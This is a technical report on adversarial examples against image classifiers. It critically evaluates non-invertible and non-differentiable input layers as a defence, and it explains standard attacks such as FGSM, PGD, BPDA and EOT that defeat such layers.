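# Non-invertible and non-differentiable input layers as a defence against adversarial examples

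## What are adversarial examples, and where does a hardening layer sit?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the change can be too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of photographs that the image network AlexNet had classified correctly, and it then labelled every one an ostrich. One family of defences adds a hardening layer, a transformation in front of the network or inside it that an attacker can neither differentiate nor invert. The hope is that an attacker who cannot trace the network's output back to individual pixels will not know which pixels to change.

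Adversarial examples are older than deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 on fooling linear spam filters, and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to generate adversarial examples by following gradients. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to fool the particular network, reduced accuracy to 0%.

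### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier f takes an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the output for x fits the true label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

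The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry for each pixel value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, computes every entry in a single backward pass by multiplying the derivatives of the layers. An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

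### The attacker's problem

Written out, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a perturbation budget ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The first, l-infinity, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The second, l2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two can rank the same changes differently. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, moving every value by 8/255 gives an l-infinity size of 0.031 and an l2 size of 1.74, while moving one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 on both.

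Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is imperceptible but produces a large l2 distance. Researchers still use these norms because they are easy to compute and make results comparable.

Yan and Yin's (2025) survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguishes untargeted attackers, who accept any wrong answer, from targeted attackers, who want a particular wrong class. For the targeted problem, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, instead of working within a fixed budget.

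### One step, then many

For a deep network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, but a crude approximation works surprisingly well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near x. On that assumption the best move within an l-infinity budget is to shift every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

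$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

A linear score shows where the force comes from. Suppose a classifier decides by a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, w·x, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Moving one pixel by 8/255 changes the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. If the attacker moves all of them, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up:

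$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\epsilon = 3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Lecture notes from MIT give the general rule that the worst-case shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of one class against another, a shift of 0.96 multiplies those odds by about 2.6. If the attacker had chosen each pixel's direction at random, the contributions would mostly have cancelled, leaving a typical shift of 0.017, which is why random noise is a weak attack. The effect on the score also grows with every pixel added, even though the l-infinity size of the change stays at 8/255 however large the image is.

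Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. That explanation is in some doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that compared the FGSM direction with random ones. An image and its adversarial version generally lay in different linear regions of the network, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models, and FGSM works on deep networks whether or not linearity is the reason.

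If the loss surface bends, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. For l-infinity, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. The method is called descent even though the attacker increases the loss, because this is the same as descending on the negative of the loss. The attack normally starts from a random point inside the budget.

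PGD could get stuck on a poor local maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar values of the loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which assumes that the gradients are informative. PGD became the standard test.

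### What the attacker knows, and how robustness is scored

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which NIST takes to include the training data, the architecture and any defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception for defences that use randomness: the attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not the draw itself. White-box access is a demanding assumption, used to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

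A black-box attacker works only from the system's answers or attacks a substitute network. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient without backpropagation by slightly changing one pixel at a time and watching the score. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries for a single gradient of a 200-by-200 colour image. There are more efficient methods, and according to NIST the recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for a successful attack. Some of them use only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a similar network, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the real target. This works because networks share many of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST images to fool one small network, then fed them to another with a different number of units. The second network got 20.3%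 of them wrong, but larger random noise caused it no errors. Gray-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

A defence has a clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and a robust accuracy, which is the share it still gets right after an attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that works. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

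Most of the experiments use three datasets:

- MNIST has small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixel values each, in ten classes. An ordinary network in the experiments of Athalye and colleagues reached 99.3% clean accuracy. A common l-infinity budget is 0.3, which is large, but the digits are nearly black and white and survive it.
- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. The ordinary network there reached 95%, and the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255.
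- ImageNet, in its common version, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. The corresponding figure was 78%, and a common budget is 4/255.

A defence that works on MNIST may well fail on the other two datasets, because MNIST digits are so simple that a model can still recognise them after discarding most of the detail in the image.

### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

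The defence against which researchers measure others is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and the expectation is an average over the data. For each batch of images, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The quality of the inner attack matters. Networks that trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples and remained defenceless against PGD. The method blocks no gradients, so an attacker can run PGD on the finished network without any special preparation.

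Their CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, shows how far the score depends on the attack and on the attacker's access:

| Attack | Network that the attacker used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
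| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Only the fourth row provides much evidence about the worst case. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence a year later and got 47%, close to the original figure.

Results have improved a good deal since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In the *VanillaBench* comparison (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model as of July 2026 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Bunzel found that 96 robust models for that task had clean accuracy averaging 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Training also takes longer, because every batch needs its own attack. An effective hardening layer that reduced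 accuracy only slightly and needed no extra training would be an attractive alternative.

### Where the hardening layer goes

A hardening layer, g, transforms the input before the classifier, f, receives it, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). Many designs keep g(x) close to x, for instance by removing noise from the image, so the defender can add g to an existing classifier. Other designs change the input so much that the defender has to train f on the transformed data. By extension, the term covers a layer deeper inside the network that serves the same purpose.

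A layer is non-differentiable if it has no gradient, or one that is zero or useless almost everywhere. For example, if g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the derivative at 0.52 is zero. At 0.55 the output jumps to 0.6 and there is no derivative. Backpropagation multiplies by these derivatives, so an attacker who runs PGD on f(g(x)) gets a gradient of all zeros. This is a case of gradient masking, where useful gradients are missing even though adversarial examples exist. Changing the pixel can still change the output of g, because a shift of 8/255 takes 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) exploits this by using the real layer in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.

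A layer is non-invertible if nobody can accurately recover its input from its output, either because the information is gone or because the computation would take too long. Projecting an image to fewer dimensions loses information. For example, if g replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, the pairs (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) both become 0.4, and nobody can tell from the output which pair went in. Two inputs with the same output form a collision. A linear projection from 3,072 values to 100 has many collisions, because the input can vary in at least 2,972 independent directions without changing the output.

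Non-invertibility and non-differentiability are independent properties. The averaging layer cannot be inverted, but its derivative with respect to each pixel is exactly one half everywhere, so PGD can still use gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues note that when g is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the combined system is often enough to defeat the defence. If g instead replaces each of the 256 brightness levels with a different one from a fixed, scrambled table, anyone with the table can undo it perfectly, but neighbouring levels go to unrelated outputs, so there is no slope to follow. Rounding is both non-invertible and non-differentiable, which makes it easy to credit one property with an effect of the other.

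## Why would a layer that cannot be differentiated or inverted stop an attack?

The case for such layers comes from one research group, based mostly at Pennsylvania State University. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) set out the idea and two designs in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*. They then gave a fuller argument and a third design in *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity* (2016, revised 2017).

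Wang and colleagues objected that earlier defences failed once the attacker knew about them. In their test of adversarial training on MNIST, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 74.9% of adversarial examples made using an ordinary network, but only 21.9% of those made using the adversarially trained network itself. They wanted a defence that would still work when the attacker knew its full design, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

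### Two ways back to the pixels

The layer is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. They may still exist near every image, but the classifier would be safe in practice if nobody could find one in a reasonable time, much as a combination lock is safe although some combination opens it.

For a defended system f(g(x)), the chain rule splits the gradient that the usual attacks need into two factors:

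$$\frac{\partial L(f(g(x)),y)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L(f(g(x)),y)}{\partial g(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}$$

Anyone who has the network f can compute the gradient with respect to g(x), which gives the direction in which to push g(x). The derivative of g then converts that direction into changes to the pixels. If g has no usable derivative, backpropagation stops at the output of g.

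The attacker then has another option. Suppose g is a compiled program that converts images to an unusual colour format, and the attacker has a converter for the way back but no derivatives. The attacker can alter the converted image and convert the result back. Wang and colleagues write this inversion attack, for an ordinary gradient step, as

$$x_{adv} = g^{-1}\!\left(g(x) + \frac{\partial L(f(g(x)),y)}{\partial g(x)}\right)$$

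The general formula also covers higher derivatives, so it includes attacks based on Newton's method. To block both backpropagation and inversion, the layer g has to be non-differentiable and non-invertible.

The paper also requires g to preserve the distribution of the data, which standard hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 fail to do. A hash function turns any file into a short string of bits that looks random, and changing one pixel of an image changes the string completely. The function has no useful derivative, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards, so it meets the other two requirements about as well as anything could. But two pictures of the same digit get unrelated strings, which leaves the classifier with almost no pattern to learn. Wang and colleagues rejected hashing because of this loss of accuracy and looked for a transformation that keeps similar images close together.

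They also expected such a transformation to make the classifier more robust, even to adversarial examples that an attacker had made elsewhere. If g compresses an image to fewer numbers, it may discard much of the attacker's change, and if it keeps similar inputs together, an adversarial image should land among the ordinary images it resembles. This claim is about which adversarial examples exist, and it could be true even if g blocked no gradients.

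### The designed linear mapping

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and describes each image by its position along them. For MNIST, 100 of these positions keep over 90% of the variance in the original 784 pixels. PCA is easy to undo approximately, because multiplying the 100 numbers by the transpose of the PCA matrix gives a close copy of the image. Wang and colleagues used PCA to show that inversion attacks work. They altered the PCA representations of digits, mapped them back to images, and gave the images to an ordinary network, which classified only 34.0% of them correctly.

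Their designed linear mapping tries to spoil this reconstruction. It keeps some PCA directions, between 5 and 95 of the 100 outputs in the experiments. The remaining outputs are weighted sums of the pixels from a matrix whose columns, one for each pixel, are highly correlated, so that these outputs hardly distinguish one pixel from another. Finally, the mapping adds random noise ω to all the outputs:

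$$g(x) = Cx + \omega, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} B \\ A \end{pmatrix}$$

B holds the PCA directions and A the correlated columns.

The theoretical support for non-invertibility here is weak. Results on linear regression give a lower and an upper bound on the error of reconstructing x. The lower bound grows with the noise, while the correlated columns raise the upper bound, which the paper says allows a larger range of errors. A higher upper bound does not guarantee a larger error, so an attacker may still be able to reconstruct x well. The paper reports large errors when inverting the mapping by linear regression, but that result covers only one method.

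### DrLIM

The other design in that paper uses DrLIM, short for dimensionality reduction by learning an invariant mapping, an existing technique that trains a convolutional network G on pairs of images. If D is the distance between the two outputs, the loss for a pair is

$$\tfrac12 D^2 \;\text{ if the images are similar}, \qquad \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2 \;\text{ if they are dissimilar}$$

Training therefore pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they are a distance m apart. With m = 1, a dissimilar pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.18 to the loss, and one at distance 1.2 adds nothing. Wang and colleagues counted two digits as similar if they had the same label and reduced each image to 30 numbers, so the layer already does much of the classification.

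### Locally linear embedding

Locally linear embedding (LLE), the group's third design, describes each point by its position among its neighbours. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants*, divide it into three steps:

1. For every training image, find its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the weights, adding up to one, with which a blend of those neighbours comes closest to the image.
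3. Find a shorter list of numbers for every image, so that the same weights still rebuild each list from its neighbours' lists as closely as possible.

The third step has an exact solution, given by the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. Wang and colleagues fed the resulting lists, each 200 numbers long for MNIST, into an ordinary network and called the combination LLE-DNN.

They argued that LLE is non-differentiable because it is non-parametric, meaning that no formula with a fixed number of parameters converts an image into its list of numbers. Other methods of this kind, such as t-SNE, normally produce two or three numbers per image for plotting, which is too few for a good classifier.

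### What the experiments found

The linear mapping and DrLIM were tested only on transferred attacks. The attacker made adversarial digits using an ordinary network, which classified 10.2% of them correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 74.9%, with 97.9% accuracy on clean digits. The best version of the linear mapping, which took half its outputs from PCA and used the larger of two noise levels, scored 73.9% on the adversarial digits and 95.7% on clean ones. DrLIM scored 86.2% and 96.2%, respectively.

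DrLIM's advantage is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on only five of the ten digits, which is an easier problem. More importantly, they report no results for adversarial examples made on either defended network, although they had used that same test to show the weakness of adversarial training.

The LLE experiments went further. Wang and colleagues used three datasets and adjusted the attack to each:

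- On MNIST, the l-infinity budget was at most 0.15, half the size that later became common. The group also ran an l2 attack and an l0 attack, which limits the number of pixels changed.
- The malware data recorded which file operations a Windows program performed, as a list of ones and zeros, with 26,078 programs for training and 6,000 for testing. The attacker could add operations to a malicious program but not remove any, so as not to break it.
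- The IMDB data held 25,000 film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. The attacker replaced a single word, and the researchers chose the replacement by hand to preserve the meaning.

Clean accuracy barely suffered. LLE-DNN got 98.19% on MNIST, 93.56% on malware and 87.79% on IMDB, where an ordinary network got 98.45%, 92.97% and 87.89%. Under attack, the accuracies were:

| Data and attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training, "black-box" | Adversarial training, "white-box" | LLE-DNN, "black-box" | LLE-DNN, "white-box" |
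|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 6.86% | 89.09% | 33.94% | 95.25% | 97.02% |
| MNIST, l2 | 6.40% | 96.23% | 14.44% | 96.59% | 97.45% |
| MNIST, l0 | 7.50% | 84.33% | 8.89% | 86.12% | 87.49% |
| Malware, l0 | 26.19% | 96.70% | 43.09% | 95.02% | 94.66% |
| IMDB, l-infinity | 28.10% | 87.43% | 50.78% | 87.58% | 87.47% |
| IMDB, l2 | 29.56% | 87.66% | 51.0% | 87.69% | 87.53% |

On these figures LLE-DNN looks nearly immune, but both the "black-box" and the "white-box" attacks are transfer attacks in the usual terminology. In both, the attacker trained a substitute network, attacked it, and gave the resulting inputs to the real target. The paper calls an attack "black-box" if the attacker trained the substitute in the ordinary way, and "white-box" if the attacker trained it with the same defence as the target.

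For LLE-DNN, the "white-box" attacker could not backpropagate through LLE, so the group trained a neural network to imitate it and attacked the imitation. Such stand-ins can work against other layers, but the paper does not report how closely this one matched LLE. Even a stand-in that matches a layer's outputs well can get its slopes wrong. The group suggested that there might be a theoretical limit to how well a parametric model can imitate a non-parametric one, which would act as a natural defence. The experiment does not show whether the result came from such a limit or from a poor imitation.

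On all three MNIST attacks, LLE-DNN did better against the attacker who knew about the defence than against the one who did not. That should not happen if both attacks are effective, since an attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler method. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of obfuscated gradients, the form of gradient masking that comes from a defence's design. On malware and IMDB, the informed attacker did better by less than half a percentage point.

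The l-infinity attack was also weak. It was the single-step FGSM, according to a footnote in the 2018 conference version, *Defending against Adversarial Samples without Security through Obscurity*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues. The comparison with adversarial training also needs care, because it used the early form of that method, which trains on FGSM examples and can leave a network defenceless against PGD.

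### Are the layers really non-differentiable?

The designed linear mapping does not prevent an attacker from computing gradients. The derivative of Cx + ω with respect to x is C, so the attacker can compute the loss gradient at the output of g and multiply it by the transpose of C. This works even though the columns of C are correlated. The noise ω does not depend on x, so it drops out of this derivative. If the noise still makes the gradients too erratic, the attacker can average them over several draws.

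DrLIM is a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and continuing the backward pass for one more layer gives the gradient at the pixels. The 2016 paper nevertheless claims that any non-invertible transformation blocks gradients. Averaging two pixels is a counterexample, because it loses information but lets gradients through. The LLE paper improves the argument by treating non-invertibility and non-differentiability as separate requirements.

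LLE is the interesting case. In its basic form it handles only the images in the training set. Bengio (2003), in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering*, noted that there was no straightforward way to add a new point short of recomputing the eigenvectors. A classifier has to handle new images, and the LLE-DNN paper does not specify how it did so. A common method, which Ghojogh and colleagues list as linear reconstruction, is to find the new image's k nearest training images x₁, …, x_k, compute the blending weights, and apply them to the lists y₁, …, y_k that LLE has already assigned to those neighbours:

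$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j(x)\, y_j, \qquad w(x) = \frac{G^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top G^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad G_{jl} = (x-x_j)\cdot(x-x_l)$$

Here **1** is a column of ones. The formula for the weights is the exact solution that Ghojogh and colleagues derive.

While the k nearest neighbours of x stay the same, each entry of G is a quadratic polynomial in the pixel values. Inverting G takes only additions, multiplications and a division by its determinant, so every weight is a ratio of polynomials in the pixel values. Such a ratio is smooth wherever G is invertible, and practitioners add a small constant to the diagonal of G where it might not be. Since the lists y_j are constants, g(x) is also smooth until the neighbours change, and anyone can calculate its derivative.

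In a two-pixel example, the image x = (0.3, 0.1) has the neighbours (0, 0) and (1, 0), to which LLE has assigned the single numbers 2 and 5 respectively. The blend closest to x takes 0.7 of the first neighbour and 0.3 of the second, so g(x) = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9. If the attacker raises the first pixel to 0.35, the weights become 0.65 and 0.35, and g(x) rises to 3.05. The slope of g is therefore 3 for the first pixel, and it is zero for the second because changing that pixel does not change the closest blend.

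When x moves far enough to exchange one neighbour for another, g(x) can jump. Between jumps, LLE is smooth and its slope is generally nonzero, whereas the slope of rounding is zero. PGD recomputes its gradient at every step and can find the neighbours again each time. It would take an experiment to find out how often an attack on MNIST within a budget of 0.15 would cross a jump, and how much the jumps would disturb it.

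The defender could instead rerun all of LLE with each new image included. That would be slow for both the defender and the attacker, but it would not remove the slopes. While the neighbours stay fixed, the weights change smoothly, and so do the eigenvectors as long as the eigenvalues are distinct.

Wang and colleagues argued that, without a closed formula for LLE, one can find its derivative only numerically, by changing x slightly and measuring how much g(x) changes. But a numerical derivative is enough for an attacker, who needs 785 evaluations to estimate a full gradient for an MNIST digit. They also argued that the continuity of g is difficult to define because images are discrete. Every network that reads 8-bit images has discrete inputs, however, and attackers can still differentiate those networks.

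The three requirements are in tension, because the one that keeps the classifier accurate tends to restore the information that non-differentiability was supposed to remove. A classifier can learn from g(x) only if similar images get similar representations, which is why the group chose LLE over a hash. But if a small change to the image moves g(x) a small distance, an attacker can try changes and observe which of them help.

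### Do the proofs show that inversion is hard?

Both papers try to prove that inverting their non-linear layers is NP-hard, but neither proof is valid. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves all cases of one efficiently.

For LLE, the attacker is supposed to have the lists for a whole set of images and to want the images back. The proof lets the attacker recover the blending weights from the lists, which is easy. What remains is to find images that fit the weights:

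$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_N} \sum_i \Big\| x_i - \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j \Big\|^2$$

This problem is easy to solve, because setting every pixel of every image to zero gives a total of zero, which is the minimum. That solution does not recover the original images, so the formula does not express the task of inverting LLE.

To get a hard problem, Wang and colleagues also require the images to sum to zero and each pixel to lie between −1 and 1. The difficulty of this constrained problem would not show that the original is hard, because adding constraints can make an easy problem hard. For example, finding the shortest road between two towns is easy, but it becomes hard if the road must pass through every other town on the way. Even the constrained problem has an obvious solution, since all-zero images satisfy both new constraints.

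The proof avoids that solution by rewriting the requirement that the images sum to zero as a quadratic inequality containing a positive constant α. All-zero images would satisfy the inequality only if α ≤ 0, so the rewritten problem excludes them and is not equivalent to the previous one. The paper then notes that the new problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general, but particular problems in such a class can still be easy. A proof that inverting LLE is hard would have to show that anyone who could invert it could also solve a problem already known to be hard.

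The DrLIM proof fails because the supposedly NP-hard problem in it is easy to solve. The proof replaces the convolutional network with a linear map, G(x) = Wx, and the problem is to find the differences between pairs of images, δ, that minimise the training loss. This is a quadratic problem with a non-convex constraint, and its form is the only basis for the claim that it is NP-hard. For a similar pair, δ = 0 gives zero loss. For a dissimilar pair, any δ for which Wδ is not zero can be scaled up until the length of Wδ reaches m, which also gives zero loss. The 2016 paper says that the true, non-linear problem must be at least as hard as the linear one, but because the linear one is easy, this does not show that the non-linear one is hard.

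Even a correct proof of NP-hardness would not have shown that the defence works. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its practical instances are easy, which is why cryptographers want problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. The proofs also concern recovering the original images, which the attacker already has. The attacker only needs an image within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong, and does not have to undo a step in the space of g(x) exactly to find one.

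Approximate inverses of LLE had been available for years. Ghojogh and colleagues describe one that they trace to *Think Globally, Fit Locally* (Saul and Roweis, 2003). To approximately invert a list y, the method finds the training images whose lists are nearest to y, computes the weights that best rebuild y from those lists, and blends the images with the same weights. This requires searching for neighbours and solving a small linear system.

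The result is a mixture of training digits and may well lie outside the attacker's budget around x. An attacker who knows x could reduce this problem by reconstructing one image from g(x) and another from the altered list, then adding only the difference between them to x. It is unknown whether this works against LLE-DNN. The formula for the inversion attack is incomplete because it doesn't include the budget. A rough inverse may be good enough for an attack, but even an exact inverse can be useless if it turns small changes in g(x) into large changes in x.

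### The attacks that nobody ran

Both the LLE paper and its conference version assume that the attacker uses derivatives. Guo and colleagues argue that any other method would still have to be computationally efficient, which is difficult without derivatives. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but black-box attacks now need few queries. An attacker who only queries the system does not need g to have a derivative or an inverse. Guo and colleagues ran no attack of this kind, and the conference version repeats the earlier results table without a new one.

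No outside group appears to have published a re-test of the designed linear mapping, the DrLIM defence or LLE-DNN. The closest is a test of a simpler PCA defence, which trains a classifier on only the first few principal components of each image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes white-box attacks on 26 such MNIST models. The most robust used 25 components and was nearly three times as robust as the model that kept all 784. Discarding information therefore helped a simple, fully connected network somewhat, but that network was still less secure than an undefended convolutional network, and PCA gave no benefit to a convolutional one. The paper concluded that PCA is not a secure defence against white-box attacks.

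That result is evidence against the linear mapping, which takes some of its outputs from PCA and is just as easy to differentiate. It is weak evidence about LLE-DNN and does not overturn its published 97.02%, which was measured using a one-step attack on an imitation of the layer.

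## How can an attacker succeed when the layer gives no gradient?

An attacker who gets no gradient through a hardening layer can either make up a usable gradient for it or search for an adversarial example without gradients. Both approaches only run the layer forwards, so they work equally well whether or not it is invertible.

### Inventing a slope

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.52, 0.47). The layer g rounds each one down to the nearest tenth, which gives (0.5, 0.4). The classifier f subtracts the second value from the first to get a score of 0.1, and the sign of the score determines the class. A tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the rounded values, so the true gradient is (0, 0) and PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

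BPDA applies the real rounding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats the layer as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The identity has a slope of 1, so BPDA takes the gradient at the pixels to be the gradient of f at the rounded values, (1, −1). To lower the score, the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second. A step of 0.05 produces (0.47, 0.52), which the layer rounds to (0.4, 0.5). The score is now −0.1 and the class has flipped.

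Smaller steps also work. With a step size of 0.01, the score stays at 0.1 for the first two steps, but the stand-in still gives the direction (1, −1), and the third step, to (0.49, 0.50), flips the class.

Using the identity in this way is the straight-through estimator, which Athalye and colleagues trace to work from 2013 by Bengio, Léonard and Courville on training networks with random neurons. It suits any layer that keeps g(x) close to x, as denoising and compression do:

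$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Giving a preprocessing layer an identity backward pass also takes very little work. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a toolbox that does this for any such layer in a single line of code.

The invented slope works for rounding because the jumps in individual pixels average out to that slope over thousands of pixels. In the linear example from the start of the report, there are 3,072 pixels, the weights have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. If the pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 8/255 carries about 31% of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The average change is therefore about 0.031 per pixel, the same as without the layer, and the score still moves by about 0.96.

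The attack can work even when the stand-in is quite inaccurate. If the stand-in gives the right sign for only 60% of the pixels in that example, the score still moves by 0.19, compared with a typical 0.017 for random signs. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks with BPDA often need more iterations than ordinary attacks, because each step is slightly wrong.

### Layers that change the representation

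The identity will not do if g(x) looks nothing like x, for instance because g turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. The attacker then needs a differentiable function s that approximates g. It can be a formula with ramps where g has jumps, which is how Athalye and colleagues handled thermometer encoding, a code that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. It can also be a neural network, which the attacker trains on pairs of x and g(x) after running the layer on many images. The attack then repeats four steps:

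1. Run the real layer and the classifier on the current image.
2. Backpropagate through f to get the gradient of the loss at g(x).
3. Multiply this by the derivatives of s to get a gradient at the pixels.
4. Take a PGD step, pull the image back inside the budget, and check whether the real system now gets it wrong.

As a formula, with J_s(x) for the matrix of derivatives of s:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

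Step 1 uses the real layer rather than s. Using s there would make the whole system differentiable, but the attacker would be evaluating f at points that the real layer never produces and checking for success on the wrong system. In the rounding example, an attacker who leaves out the rounding sees the sign change at (0.494, 0.496), but the real layer rounds both pixels to 0.4, which is a tie. Athalye and colleagues tried using s in step 1 against two defences. It was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model.

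The "white-box" test of LLE-DNN took the same shortcut with its neural imitation of LLE, which is another reason to distrust the 97.02%.

### Averaging over a random layer

Some layers transform each input at random, so a gradient computed for one draw may be of little use for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws k transformations t₁, …, t_k at every step and computes

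$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

Averaging the gradient over k draws divides its random error by √k. If the layer is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate each of the k gradients.

Often k can be small, because a modest sample is enough to estimate the average. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network, had been tested by its designers with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They also attacked a defence that randomly resizes each ImageNet picture and pads it with zeros, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers' best attack had left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they had called an attack over many more of these combinations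 "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0% without going through all the combinations, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

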